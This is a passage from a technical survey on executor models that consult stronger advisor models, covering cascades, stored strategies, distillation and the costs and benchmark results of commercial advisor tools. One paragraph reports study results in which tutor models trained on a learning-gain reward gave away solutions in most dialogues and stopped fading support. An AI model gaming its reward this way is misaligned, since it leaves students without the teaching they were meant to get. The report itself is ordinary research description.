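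The learner takes the best route it can find, so the best teacher uses that route to infer which connections the learner probably doesn't know. It then reveals the connection with the highest expected gain. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the learner doesn't know a connection worth 10 extra points, and a 20% chance that it doesn't know one worth 25. The expected gains are 7 and 5 points, so the teacher should reveal the first. A teacher that looked only at the rewards would reveal the second.

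Most of the language models chose much as this ideal teacher would. Harootonian and colleagues then asked the models to name three connections the learner probably didn't know before choosing one to reveal. The same exercise had improved human teaching. The models generally named suitable connections, but their later teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse.

An explicit perspective-taking step may therefore help a newer advisor less than it seemed to help GPT-4. However, the learner in the puzzle was a simple program that always planned perfectly with the knowledge it had. A language-model executor can also reason badly or write faulty code, so its advisor has more possible explanations to consider for a mistake.

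### What remains when the advisor has left

Most of these experiments measure success while the advisor is available or the dialogue is still in the executor's context. Ambati and colleagues, for example, tested their students on the same problem the dialogue had covered, so better results don't show that a student could solve the next problem alone.

Saha and colleagues tested whether a teacher model's explanations helped a student model with questions the teacher hadn't explained. The teacher, LLaMA-65B, explained two examples in each of five rounds, and the explained examples went into the prompt of the student, LLaMA-7B. The student then answered new questions without help. Its accuracy rose from 55.7% after the first round to 61.6% after the fifth. Its accuracy was 57.9% with the same number of examples but no explanations, and 53.9% with its own explanations. The teacher's explanations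 helped with new questions, but only while they remained in the prompt.

Lică and colleagues tested agents after their partners had left. The agents kept the beliefs in their semantic memory but could no longer ask for help. They either collected dirt again or, after working with a partner on a related task, collected wood for the first time.

| Model | Dirt, no earlier partner | Dirt, after the partner left | Wood, no earlier partner | Wood, after work on a related task |
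|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 37.5% | 37.5% | 33% | 42% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 29% | 42% | 50% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 12.5% | 25% | 7% | 17% |

Mistral-7B kept none of its improvement on dirt. After working with GPT-4, Mixtral kept about a third of the 37.5 points it had gained. Agents that had worked with a partner did better than the others in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth. Averaged over all six, their success rate was about 37%, compared with about 28% for the others. With so few trials, even that difference could be chance. The agents with earlier partners may also have learned from their own previous attempts. A better comparison would give the other agents the same number of attempts without a partner.

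Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, used a stricter test of what a student takes from a conversation. They trained tutors to help Llama-3.1-8B with mathematics. After a dialogue about one problem, the student attempts a new one that needs the same method but has different numbers or a different story. It can still see its own messages, but the software replaces everything the tutor wrote with a placeholder. The student makes 16 attempts, and if it improves, its gain is

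learning gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

If the student's success rate rises from 25% to 55%, the gain is 0.30 / 0.75, or 0.4. A tutor cannot achieve this gain just by leaving the answer in the student's context.

Even so, tutors trained only on the reward from this test gave away solutions in 61% of dialogues. They produced the same learning gain as tutors that were also penalized for giving away a solution or stating something false. Macina and colleagues explain that giving away solutions no longer raised the reward but didn't lower it either, so training did not discourage it. Training also removed support fading, the useful habit of gradually leaving the student to work more independently. Each training dialogue covered only one problem, so tutors got no reward for making the student less dependent on them later.

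### Whether this is distillation

Lică and colleagues describe their dialogues as a form of knowledge distillation through conversation while the agents work. In their survey of agent distillation, Luo and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring an identifiable teacher, a process that extracts knowledge transferable to other tasks, and a student that retains this knowledge after losing access to the teacher. They count consultation as distillation only if its effects outlast the current task, even if the only lasting change is in stored text.

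Other researchers use "distillation" to mean a kind of training. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), for example, defines context distillation as training a student model's weights so that it answers without a certain text the way a teacher model answers with it. MindForge's dialogues are not distillation in that sense.

The 16 points that Mistral-7B gained on dirt while GPT-4 was available are not evidence of distillation under the survey's definition. The corrected beliefs in semantic memory can qualify because they come from a known partner, apply to later tasks and remain after the conversation, but the agent must also perform better later. Mistral-7B's later result on dirt was unchanged, so it provides no evidence of distillation. The results for the other models and for wood are encouraging but uncertain.

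The explained examples in Saha and colleagues' experiment also meet the condition if the software keeps them for later sessions. The conversations in *The Assistance Dilemma* meet it only if someone saves the student's messages, because the student's weights don't change and it has no other memory of the lesson.

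## Keeping what was learned: stored advice and retrained weights

An ordinary cascade throws away the strong model's reasoning as soon as it has an answer. *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thoughts Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (2023) breaks down what such a system pays for each question:

cost = weak model's attempt + check of that attempt + strong model's attempt (only if the check rejects the first answer)

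Suppose a weak model's attempt costs 1 cent, a strong model's costs 10 cents, and checking an answer is free. If a hundred customers ask versions of the same hard question and the weak model's answer fails the check every time, the bill is $11. If the weak model learned from the strong model's first reply how to answer the other 99, the bill would be $1.10. An executor that doesn't keep its advisor's advice wastes money in the same way. It can save the advice as text to read later, or developers can train the advice into its weights.

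### A growing store of strategies

*From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade called Inter-Cascade that keeps the strong model's methods as text. The weak model passes a question to the strong model when its confidence, calculated from the probabilities of its answer's tokens, is below a threshold. The strong model then writes an answer and a strategy, which is a short explanation of how to solve that kind of problem. The software stores the question, strategy and answer together.

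When a new question arrives, the software converts it into a list of 384 numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. It then finds the two most similar questions in the store and adds them to the weak model's prompt, along with their strategies and answers. The store starts empty and grows with use, without changing any weights.

One published example is a question about a fog bank that takes 495 minutes to cover every 95 miles of a city 95 miles across. The software retrieved two earlier fog-bank questions with different numbers. One strategy was to divide the city's width by the segment length and multiply by the time per segment.

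The table compares Inter-Cascade with an ordinary cascade. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the weak model and Gemini 2.0 Flash the strong one. The first three sets contain school mathematics and similar problems, and the last contains multiple-choice questions about the history of NASA.

| Question set | Ordinary cascade: accuracy | Ordinary cascade: sent to strong model | Inter-Cascade: accuracy | Inter-Cascade: sent to strong model |
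|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 66.0% | 59.4% | 70.4% | 30.8% |
| GSM-Plus | 52.8% | 46.3% | 58.3% | 32.4% |
| MetaMath | 65.2% | 49.3% | 71.6% | 23.7% |
| NASA-History | 71.9% | 26.7% | 72.6% | 22.5% |

On GSM-Symbolic and GSM-Plus, both systems discarded questions that the strong model was also unsure about, so their accuracy covers only the remaining questions. Inter-Cascade discarded slightly fewer.

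The three mathematics sets suit this method because they contain many versions of the same problems. On four other sets without deliberate variants, accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 4.0 percentage points. The gain was under two points on three of them, including GSM8K, the source of the problems varied in GSM-Plus. Newer models also benefited. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the weak model and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the strong one, accuracy on GSM-Symbolic rose from 79.1% to 85.5%, and the share of questions sent to the strong model fell from 19.1% to 9.9%.

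Wu and colleagues report cost savings of 16% to 52% on the four sets in the table. These figures seem to cover only the strong model, because each one lies between the reductions in that model's input and output tokens. The full saving is probably smaller, since having to read the strategies more than doubled the weak model's token use.

### Irrelevant and wrong entries

Irrelevant strategies did little harm in these tests. On GSM-Symbolic, the weak model was right 15% of the time in the ordinary cascade, 17% with two random strategies and 48% with the two most similar ones. On NASA-History, all three figures were between 65% and 67%. Random strategies still make every prompt longer. Adding too many similar strategies lowered accuracy, and two worked best on GSM-Symbolic.

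Storing questions and answers without strategies did much more damage. On NASA-History, the weak model fell to 28% accuracy and sent 65% of the questions to the strong model. It may have copied the form of the examples and answered without reasoning, but Wu and colleagues did not test this. The result suggests that an executor that saves advice should keep the advisor's method as well as its conclusion.

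Inter-Cascade also stores wrong answers, because nobody checks them. On MetaMath and NASA-History, it kept everything the strong model wrote. The published accuracies imply that about 26% of the stored answers were wrong on MetaMath and about 37% on NASA-History. The weak model still improved from 35% to 58% on MetaMath, perhaps because a strategy can be useful even if the strong model misapplied it.

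The strategies can also contain errors. In one stored fog-bank strategy, the strong model multiplied a distance by a speed to get a time, then reached the right answer by another method. Wu and colleagues did not compare their store with one that held only correct entries, so the tests don't show how much harm the incorrect entries did.

### Worked examples and a test of agreement

*Inference-Time Distillation* (Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses stored text to help agents with tasks that take many steps. The strong model, or teacher, first completes several hundred practice tasks, and the software saves the teacher's plans, reasoning and actions. A cheaper student then does the remaining tasks, and at each step the software shows it the most similar moments from the teacher's work.

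The student proposes three actions at every step. If all three agree, the agent carries out the first. If they differ, the teacher chooses the action for that step. Agreement between repeated answers is called self-consistency, and a system that uses it to decide when to pass work to a stronger model is a self-consistency cascade. This one decides at every step, so one difficult step doesn't send the whole task to the teacher.

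Sarukkai and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the teacher and GPT-4.1 mini as the student. They tested the pair on ALFWorld's household tasks and on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email and music players. The table gives the success rate, and the cost as a share of the teacher's cost.

| Method | ALFWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 89%, 100% | 83%, 100% |
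| Student alone | 18%, 31% | 28%, 9% |
| Student with examples | 87%, 43% | 55%, 15% |
| Student with agreement test | 63%, 42% | 41%, 30% |
| Student with both | 96%, 41% | 66%, 29% |

The full system recovered 69% of the performance gap on AppWorld for about 22% of the extra cost. On ALFWorld it beat the teacher, but the teacher reached 94% when given the same examples, so the system's lead came mostly from the examples.

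Examples can offset their own cost by shortening the work. On ALFWorld, the student needed 27 steps per task without them and 12 with them. The table leaves out the cost of the teacher's practice tasks, which was $29.50 for ALFWorld and about $87 for AppWorld. Compared with using the teacher for everything, the system recovers that cost after 843 tasks on ALFWorld and 207 on AppWorld.

The agreement test was less impressive as a way to decide when to ask. On AppWorld without examples, it reached 41%, while giving the teacher a random share of the steps would have reached about 40% for the same money, judging from the random mixtures that Sarukkai and colleagues tested. It did better on ALFWorld, where it matched a random mixture that cost a third more. The researchers didn't combine the examples with random calls, so we don't know how much timing contributed to the full system's success.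 Three samples from one model can also agree on the same mistake.

The store's main weakness was missing examples. Sarukkai and colleagues had a language model examine 53 AppWorld tasks that the teacher could do but the student failed when it had only the examples to help it. The model could link the failure to the examples in 48 cases, and in 33 of those the examples lacked something the student needed. In one task, the student had to remove songs from a queue, but the software retrieved an example of how to read the queue and none of how to delete from it.

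Inter-Cascade would add an entry whenever the strong model handled such a case. Sarukkai and colleagues instead kept their store fixed, to separate the cost of building it from the cost of using it. Also saving the teacher's later steps would combine the two methods, but it could store more mistakes.

### Training a model to act as if it had the advice

Stored text takes up space in the prompt and helps only if the software retrieves it. Context distillation puts its effect into the weights, by making a student without the advice match a teacher that has read it. Training reduces

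loss = KL(teacher with advice ‖ student without advice) = Σ p(a) ln (p(a) / q(a))

where p(a) is the probability that the teacher gives to action a, and q(a) is the student's. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

Suppose the small coding agent has read the advice to print the amount between the two modules. It gives that action a probability of 90% and gives editing a module immediately 10%. Without the advice, the figures are 30% and 70%. The loss is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. If training moves the agent's probabilities without the advice to 80% and 20%, the loss falls to 0.04. At 90% and 10% the loss is zero, and the agent behaves as if it had read the advice.

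*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* applies this loss to an agent's own history. The agent attempts a task several times and can read its earlier attempts before each new one. A copy of the model then reads a condensed version of the whole history and writes a better next decision for each point in the history. Training teaches the model to make those decisions without the history. The method doesn't require running the tasks again, which matters when each attempt is slow or expensive.

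| Method | 749 software tasks solved | Average score on six text-adventure games |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 5.3% | 18.5 |
| History in the prompt | 76.4% | 45.6 |
| Trained to copy the history | 8.0% | 17.8 |
| Context distillation | 51.4% | 43.8 |

Context distillation kept 64.8% of the benefit of the history on the software tasks and 93.4% on the games. Ordinary training on the same records kept almost none, probably because the records include every failed attempt and the model learns to copy those too. Context distillation instead trains the model on the teacher's new decisions, which draw on the whole history.

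Much of what the model kept seems to apply only to the tasks it practised. Its success rate rose by 46 percentage points on those tasks, but only from 4.6% to 8.8% on 494 software tasks it hadn't practised. The records included successful repairs, so the model may have partly memorised solutions. Its success rate on new tasks still nearly doubled, including on those in unfamiliar code.

The teacher and student in this study started as the same model, so there was no stronger advisor. An advisor's replies could replace the history, because the method only requires that a model behave better with a text than without it. The student would then learn to do what the executor does after reading the advice. If the executor ignores the advice, the loss is close to zero and the student learns nothing.

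### Copying the teacher's path or correcting the student's

Developers can also train the student directly on a stronger model's actions. In trajectory imitation, the teacher completes many tasks, and the student learns to predict each of the teacher's steps. Results vary widely. Sarukkai and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini this way and reached 94% on ALFWorld, close to the 96% their system reached with stored examples. On AppWorld, a commercial training service failed to process their data. They then trained Llama-3.3-70B, which learned to predict the teacher's steps but completed none of the tasks. They had limited time to find the fault, so the failure shows that such training is difficult to get right but doesn't rule it out. MindForge's fine-tuned Minecraft agent had similar trouble.

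A student trained on fixed records from a teacher learns only from situations that the teacher got into. If it has a 2% chance of departing from the teacher's path at each step, it has a 64% chance of doing so by step 50. From then on, it may face errors that the teacher never made, and the training examples don't show how to recover. *On Policy Distillation* (2026) gives this as the reason why fixed records are a poor fit for long tasks.

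On-policy distillation trains on the student's own attempts instead. The student works on a task, and the teacher grades every token the student writes by how likely the teacher itself would have been to write it at that point. For each token, the grade is

grade = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

In the shop example, the student has a 70% chance of editing a module immediately, and the teacher has a 10% chance. If we treat the whole action as one token, its grade is ln 0.1 − ln 0.7 = −1.95. Printing the amount instead gets ln 0.9 − ln 0.3 = +1.10. Training therefore makes the student less likely to edit immediately and more likely to print. If the student has already edited the wrong module, the teacher grades the actions that follow, so the student also practices recovering from the mistake.

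On average, the student's grade is 0.7 × (−1.95) + 0.3 × 1.10, or about −1.03. Reversing the sign gives the reverse KL divergence, which weights each action by the student's probabilities instead of the teacher's. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* uses this measure and reports matching Qwen3's results on reasoning benchmarks for a fraction of the cost of reinforcement learning. The teacher grades every token, while reinforcement learning often gives one grade for a whole attempt.

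Estimates of the saving vary widely. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* reports that the method needed roughly a tenth of the computation, although the headline claims a thirtyfold cost cut. *On Policy Distillation* attributes savings of 50 to 100 times to Thinking Machines. These comparisons probably measure different things, and they come from reasoning problems, not long agent tasks. Fu, Huang and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo-V2-Flash and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have reported using this or closely related training.

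*On Policy Distillation* summarises research that found the teacher's token-by-token grades surprisingly brittle on long tasks. After the student makes a long run of mistakes, the teacher may be grading a situation it has rarely seen, so its grades may be less reliable.

Another difficulty is that a teacher can grade only what the student does. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, on-policy distillation kept 9.1% and 0.4% of the history's benefit on two text-adventure games. With the same amount of computation, training on the teacher's own written decisions kept 96.7% and 98.4%. The paper suggests that the student rarely tried the moves that the history had revealed. For example, a student that makes the right move once in a thousand attempts has only about a 10% chance of making it at least once in a hundred. A teacher that chooses the move 90% of the time would demonstrate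 it about 90 times in a hundred attempts.

These results suggest showing the student good decisions first if it would never find them alone, and grading the student's attempts once some of them succeed. But the results come from only two games, and the teacher differed from the student only in what it had read.

### Which route suits an executor

Stored strategies are the easiest to start with. Operators can use them with a commercial model whose weights they can't access, and can keep them when a newer executor replaces the old one. But the executor has to read the text again at every use, and the operator pays for that each time. The histories in the context-distillation experiments typically exceeded 80,000 tokens per task. At the price Sarukkai and colleagues paid for GPT-4.1 mini, reading 80,000 tokens costs 3.2 cents per model call, and an agent makes many calls in one task.

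A trained executor doesn't have to read stored advice, but the teacher has to write a lot of training data first. For the software tasks, the teacher had to write up to 2.8 times as much text as the 61.7 million tokens of collected history. With one sixteenth of that amount, the student kept 31.8% of the benefit instead of 64.8%. Developers also have to repeat the training whenever they change the underlying model.

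An advisor that returns only text further limits the choice of training method. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for the student's tokens, which commercial advisors rarely provide. Context distillation can work from sampled decisions alone, and in the text-adventure tests this did about as well as training on the teacher's full probabilities.

Mistakes are easier to remove from stored advice than from weights, because an operator who finds a wrong strategy in the store can delete it, while weights have no separate entry to delete. Imitation can also teach actions that the teacher later undid. In Luo and colleagues' example of a library update, a student that copied the whole session would learn to make both the broad change that broke the program and the narrow repair that followed. On-policy distillation avoids copying the teacher's missteps, but a teacher that is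 wrong will still give high grades to actions based on its error.

An executor that has learned something should ask less about that subject and keep asking about others. Inter-Cascade provides some evidence on this. On MetaMath, the weak model answered 51% of the questions itself in the ordinary cascade and 76% with stored strategies. The share of all questions that it answered itself and got wrong stayed at 22%. That share changed by less than three percentage points on each of the eight sets Wu and colleagues tested. The stored strategies therefore let the weak model handle more questions without adding many confident mistakes, but they didn't remove the ones it was already making.

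A weak model can also start asking for help too rarely. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the share it sent to the strong model fell from 18.7% to 2.6%. The system's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.7%, but the strong model alone scored 83.1%, so the weak model was keeping many questions that it should have passed on. Wu and colleagues had set its confidence threshold before giving it any strategies to read.

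Context distillation carries a similar risk, because the loss trains a model to be as sure as one that has read the advice. The coding agent in the example becomes 90% sure of its next step. If another bug looks similar but has a different cause, the agent may be just as sure, and it won't have the advice in its prompt to check against the facts. The context-distillation tests measured success with no advisor available, so they don't show whether the agent would have asked for advice at the right times.

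An operator who trains an executor or adds to its stored advice should therefore test again to find out when the executor needs help. ARIA's table of average results, for instance, describes the executor as it was when it produced those results. Once the executor can do more alone, some consultations are no longer worthwhile, but using the old table would still lead to them.

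## Advisor tools in commercial use

Developers can buy consultation as a ready-made feature instead of building a controller or training a model. Anthropic released its advisor tool in April 2026, and the documentation still lists it as a beta. The developer chooses an advisor model when setting up the executor, and the executor decides when to consult it.

### From call to reply

The executor calls the advisor like any other tool, but passes it no input. Anthropic's server sends the advisor the whole transcript, which includes the developer's instructions, the list of tools, all earlier messages and tool results, and whatever the executor has written so far in its current message. The advisor has no tools, so it can't run tests or open files that the executor hasn't read. The server removes the advisor's reasoning and passes on only the advice, usually 400 to 700 tokens. If the call fails,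 for example because the transcript is too long for the advisor's context window, the executor receives an error message and continues without advice.

An executor can still ask a specific question, because the transcript includes the text it writes just before the call. Developers can also address the advisor directly in the user's message. Anthropic found that a direct request, such as one to keep guidance under 80 words, works much better than a third-person description of what the advisor should do. A developer could use the same method to ask the advisor to give its reasons or label its guesses.

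### Advice that developers can't read

Advice from Opus 4.8 reaches the developer as ordinary text, but advice from the newer Opus 5.5 is encrypted, so the developer cannot read it. The developer's software returns the encrypted advice unchanged with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it for the executor. The developer can still see when the executor asked for advice, how many tokens the advisor used and what the executor did next.

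Encrypted advice makes failures hard to diagnose. If the shop agent consults the advisor and then rewrites the wrong module, the developer can't tell whether the advisor recommended the change or the executor ignored a warning against it. The first problem requires a better advisor, and the second an executor that follows advice. Sowietzki and colleagues could count the failures caused by ignored advice only because they could read the advice. A developer also can't save encrypted advice as a strategy for other tasks.

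The developer could tell the executor to restate the advice before acting on it, though the restatement may be incomplete or wrong. Opus 4.8 can't always be the advisor, because Anthropic requires an advisor to be at least as capable as its executor. Anthropic's coding application, Claude Code, accepts only Opus 5 or later, a Fable model or another Sonnet 5.5 as the advisor for Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*.

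The whole consultation happens within one request, so even readable advice reaches the executor before the developer can check it. A developer worried about destructive advice therefore has to check the executor's commands before running them.

### Prompting the executor to ask

According to Anthropic, executors tend to consult the advisor too rarely on coding tasks unless their instructions encourage it. Anthropic suggests instructing the executor to look around first, for example by finding the relevant files, and to consult the advisor before writing anything. The executor should ask again when it is stuck, considering a different approach, or believes it has finished. It should save its work before that final call in case the session ends while it waits. These instructions are meant to produce two or three consultations per task. Sowietzki and colleagues mainly compared ARIA with a fixed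 consultation schedule based on Anthropic's advice. That schedule did much better than random timing on SWE-bench Verified, though the tests used Google's models.

Anthropic also tested a short reminder, which the software adds before the executor's second turn if the executor hasn't yet asked for advice. The reminder raised Haiku 4.5's pass rate by about 7 percentage points and slightly lowered Opus's. It had no measurable effect on Sonnet's pass rate, even though it led Sonnet to consult the advisor more often. Sonnet did so immediately in 74% of the attempts that included a reminder, compared with 98% for Haiku.

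A reminder can also come too early. On workloads where the executor normally first asked at its seventh turn or later, a reminder at the second turn was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points. Anthropic attributes this to the executor asking before it has enough context, and says this early call can replace a better-timed one later. On a browsing workload with a usual consultation rate of 86%, the same reminder increased consultation without lowering success. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring when an executor first asks and setting any reminder for a later turn.

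A stricter prompt for Haiku requires it to consult the advisor before it first changes a file, even for a one-line edit. Haiku then doesn't have to judge whether the task is hard, which models tend to do badly. On an internal coding benchmark, this prompt raised Haiku's pass rate by about 7.5 points over the tool's built-in instructions. On a browsing benchmark with 1,266 questions, it lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Anthropic measured both results with a slightly different version of the prompt, and later added an exemption for commands that only read files.

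A similar rule for Opus raised pass rates by 7 to 10 points on tasks where it had been asking for advice too rarely. But it also made Opus ask on tasks that needed no planning, and the overall effect on a mixed workload was roughly zero. A developer needs to know how often an executor already asks, and on which tasks, before adding any of these prompts.

### When the advice conflicts with the evidence

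Anthropic suggests instructing the executor to give advice "serious weight" and to depart from it if a recommended step fails when tried, or if a primary source, such as the file itself, contradicts a specific claim. A passing test that the executor wrote doesn't count as evidence against the advice, because the test may not check for the problem the advisor raised.

In the shop example, the printed amount directly contradicts the advisor's suspicion, so the agent should follow the evidence. If the agent had only written a test of the rounding module and seen it pass, the rule would require it to keep taking the suspicion seriously.

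If the executor's findings conflict with the advice, it shouldn't silently switch from one to the other. The instructions tell it to consult the advisor once more, describe the conflict, and ask what would settle it. The advisor had the evidence the first time but may have given it too little weight. Describing the conflict is more useful than repeating the question because it directs the advisor to the contradiction. The second answer still isn't independent support.

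The rule resembles what the experiments on trust suggest, since it has the agent follow advice based on evidence and not on the advisor's status. Anthropic's figures are for whole prompts, so they don't show how much this rule contributes to success.

### The price of one consultation

The advisor reads the transcript and writes a reply, so the price of a call is

price = transcript tokens × input price + advisor's output tokens × output price

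Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens in October 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Fable 5.2, a more capable model, at $8 and $40. An advisor typically produces 1,400 to 1,800 tokens, including the reasoning that the server removes. The table assumes 1,600.

| Advisor | 10,000-token transcript | 150,000-token transcript |
|---|---|---|
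| Opus 5.5 | 7 cents | 63 cents |
| Fable 5.2 | 14 cents | $1.26 |

Anthropic describes output as the advisor's largest cost, but this is true only for short transcripts. Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, so the input costs more than the output once the transcript is more than five times as long as the output, which in this case means longer than 8,000 tokens.

The executor's steps are cheaper because it can reread most of its transcript from a cache, a stored copy of text the model has already processed. For a Sonnet 5.5 executor, this costs $0.20 per million tokens. With a 150,000-token transcript, a step that writes 500 tokens costs about 3.5 cents, and consulting Opus 5.5 at that point costs as much as 18 such steps. An early consultation costs 7 cents and pays for itself if it saves just over two of those late steps, so an expensive advisor can make a task cheaper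 overall. A check just before delivery has few steps left to save, so it has to improve the results enough to justify its price.

Developers can also turn on caching for the advisor. Suppose the executor consults Opus 5.5 when the transcript has 10,000, 140,000 and 150,000 tokens. The three readings cost $1.20 without caching and about $0.78 with it, if the cache hasn't expired. With only the first two consultations, caching raises the cost from $0.60 to $0.70, because storing text in the cache costs more than reading it once without caching. Anthropic recommends caching only for three or more consultations. Claude Code doesn't cache the advisor's reading, and it has no setting to limit the number of advisor calls, so users can only ask for fewer in their instructions.

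On hard problems, the advisor can write much more than usual. In an Anthropic test, advisors averaged 4,200 to 5,900 tokens without a limit and 630 to 840 with a limit of 2,048. At Opus 5.5's price, the limit saves 7 to 10 cents per call. Anthropic detected no loss of quality, but it used only 40 problems per setting, so it could have missed even a ten-point drop in accuracy.

### What Anthropic has measured

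When the tool launched, Anthropic reported that an Opus 4.6 advisor raised Haiku 4.5's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, from 19.7% to 41.2%. That difference is too large to be due to chance over 1,266 problems. The comparison was also fairly well controlled, because Haiku had thinking switched off in both runs and didn't use the suggested coding prompt with the advisor. Haiku with the advisor scored 29% lower than Sonnet 4.6 alone but cost 85% less per task.

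With an advisor, Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.7 points on SWE-bench Multilingual at 11.9% lower cost, but this result is harder to interpret because the prompt and the thinking setting also changed. Switching thinking off saves tokens, so it may account for some or all of the lower cost. Sonnet also scored higher and cost less with an advisor on BrowseComp, a research test, and Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The advisor runs used the suggested coding prompt on BrowseComp but not on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so some of the improvement on BrowseComp could have come from the prompt.

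Anthropic's *Claude models explained* reports a later result for a newer pair, Sonnet 5 with Fable 5 as its advisor. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Pro, the pair scored within 10% of Fable 5 alone, at 63% of the price. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost* reports that the pair reached about 92% of Fable 5's performance, with Sonnet 5 consulting its advisor roughly once per task.

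These percentages don't show how well Sonnet did alone. Krohn gives figures for all three set-ups on 482 tasks in the podcast episode *The Open-Weight 2.8-Trillion Parameter Competing at the Frontier*. Sonnet 5 alone solved just over 75% at $0.75 per task, the pair solved 84% at $1.40, and Fable 5 alone solved 92% at more than $2. Adding the advisor nearly doubled the cost of using Sonnet.

If the pair's $1.40 per task was 63% of Fable's price, Fable cost about $2.22 per task. The pair closed 9 points of the 17-point performance gap, or about 53%, for 44% of the extra cost. For the same $1.40, a developer could have sent a random 44% of the tasks to Fable and the rest to the weaker model, and expected to solve about 82.5%. The pair's lead over that random mixture is 1.5 points, within the margin of error for 482 tasks. A pair that reaches 92% of the stronger model's performance may therefore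 be little better value than randomly dividing tasks between the two models.

Anthropic also reports that the benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's. This follows from the asking rule, because an advisor of similar ability can add little, while consulting it costs the same. Anthropic still allows equally capable models to advise each other, and in Claude Code it suggests pairing Opus with Opus for high-stakes tasks that need a second check. The second copy may catch an oversight, but it is likely to make some of the same mistakes as the first.

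Lehrburger (2026), in *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*, describes a small test that illustrates both the shrinking benefit and the cost. An agent for an invented insurance company decided whether to approve or deny each of ten car-insurance claims, or pass it to a supervisor or the fraud unit. Each set-up handled the ten claims twice.

| Set-up | Correct decisions out of 20 | Cost per claim |
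|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 alone | 11 | 1.9 cents |
| Haiku 4.5 with Opus 5 advisor | 16 | 11.1 cents |
| Sonnet 5 alone, low effort | 17 | 5.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5 with Opus 5 advisor, low effort | 16 | 6.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5 alone, medium effort | 20 | 5.0 cents |
| Opus 5 alone, low effort | 20 | 12.1 cents |

The advisor seemed to help Haiku but not Sonnet, although with so few claims both differences could be due to chance. Advice made Haiku nearly six times as expensive, partly because every transcript began with about 13,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions, mostly an underwriting manual, which cost about 6.5 cents for the Opus advisor to read. Haiku with its advisor cost almost as much as Opus alone and made more mistakes. Sonnet at medium effort made no mistakes and cost less than half as much.

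Lehrburger reports that the agents decided correctly on the claims they asked about and made their mistakes on borderline cases that they decided without asking. He concludes that the tool works best when an easily checked outside signal, such as a large payout or a fraud score within a certain range, triggers the consultation, because an executor that can't judge a hard case often can't recognise one either. Anthropic lets developers force a consultation with some executors, but not with Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5. With those models, the software can only add a reminder when the signal appears.

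The insurance test also shows why a developer should compare an advisor with other improvements to the executor. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, describes an automated search for a cheaper customer-support agent. The search replaced Opus 4.8 at high effort with Sonnet 5 at low effort and corrected the agent's instructions based on its failures. On 14 tickets that the search hadn't used, the new agent, which had no advisor, was 90.5% accurate, compared with 78.6% for the original, at about a fifth of the cost. Fourteen tickets are too few for a precise estimate, but better instructions and a different effort setting cost little to try.

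Anthropic's tests provide good evidence that an advisor can help a particular executor on a particular benchmark, especially where the gain is as large as Haiku's on BrowseComp. The company has also published unfavourable results, such as those on harmful reminders and the insurance test. But outsiders can't repeat the tests on its internal benchmarks, and Anthropic chooses which models, settings and results to publish. None of these tests compares calls timed by the executor with the same number of calls at random moments, so they can't show how much of a gain comes from good timing. Developers still need to test the executor alone, the advisor alone and the pair on their own tasks, as Anthropic recommends.

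### Advisors from other providers

OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, launched its own advisor tool, *Advisor*, in June 2026. It lets any model from any provider advise, so a Google executor can consult an Anthropic model. An advisor from another company might share fewer of the executor's mistakes, which would make its agreement more informative. The advisor might also be weaker than the executor, because the developer can choose any model.

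The executor writes a question for OpenRouter's advisor instead of sending an empty request. OpenRouter says developers can also forward the transcript, except in the version that accepts requests in Anthropic's format. That version ignores the developer's limit on the number of consultations and applies OpenRouter's fixed limit. A developer who moves an agent from Anthropic's service without changing the code could therefore pay for more advice than intended.

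OpenRouter illustrates the saving with a coding session in which two or three of fifty tool calls are consultations. The price depends heavily on how much the advisor reads. If it read a 150,000-token transcript each time, three consultations with Opus 5.5 would cost about $1.90 at Anthropic's prices, more than the other 47 steps combined, which would cost about $1.65 at 3.5 cents each.
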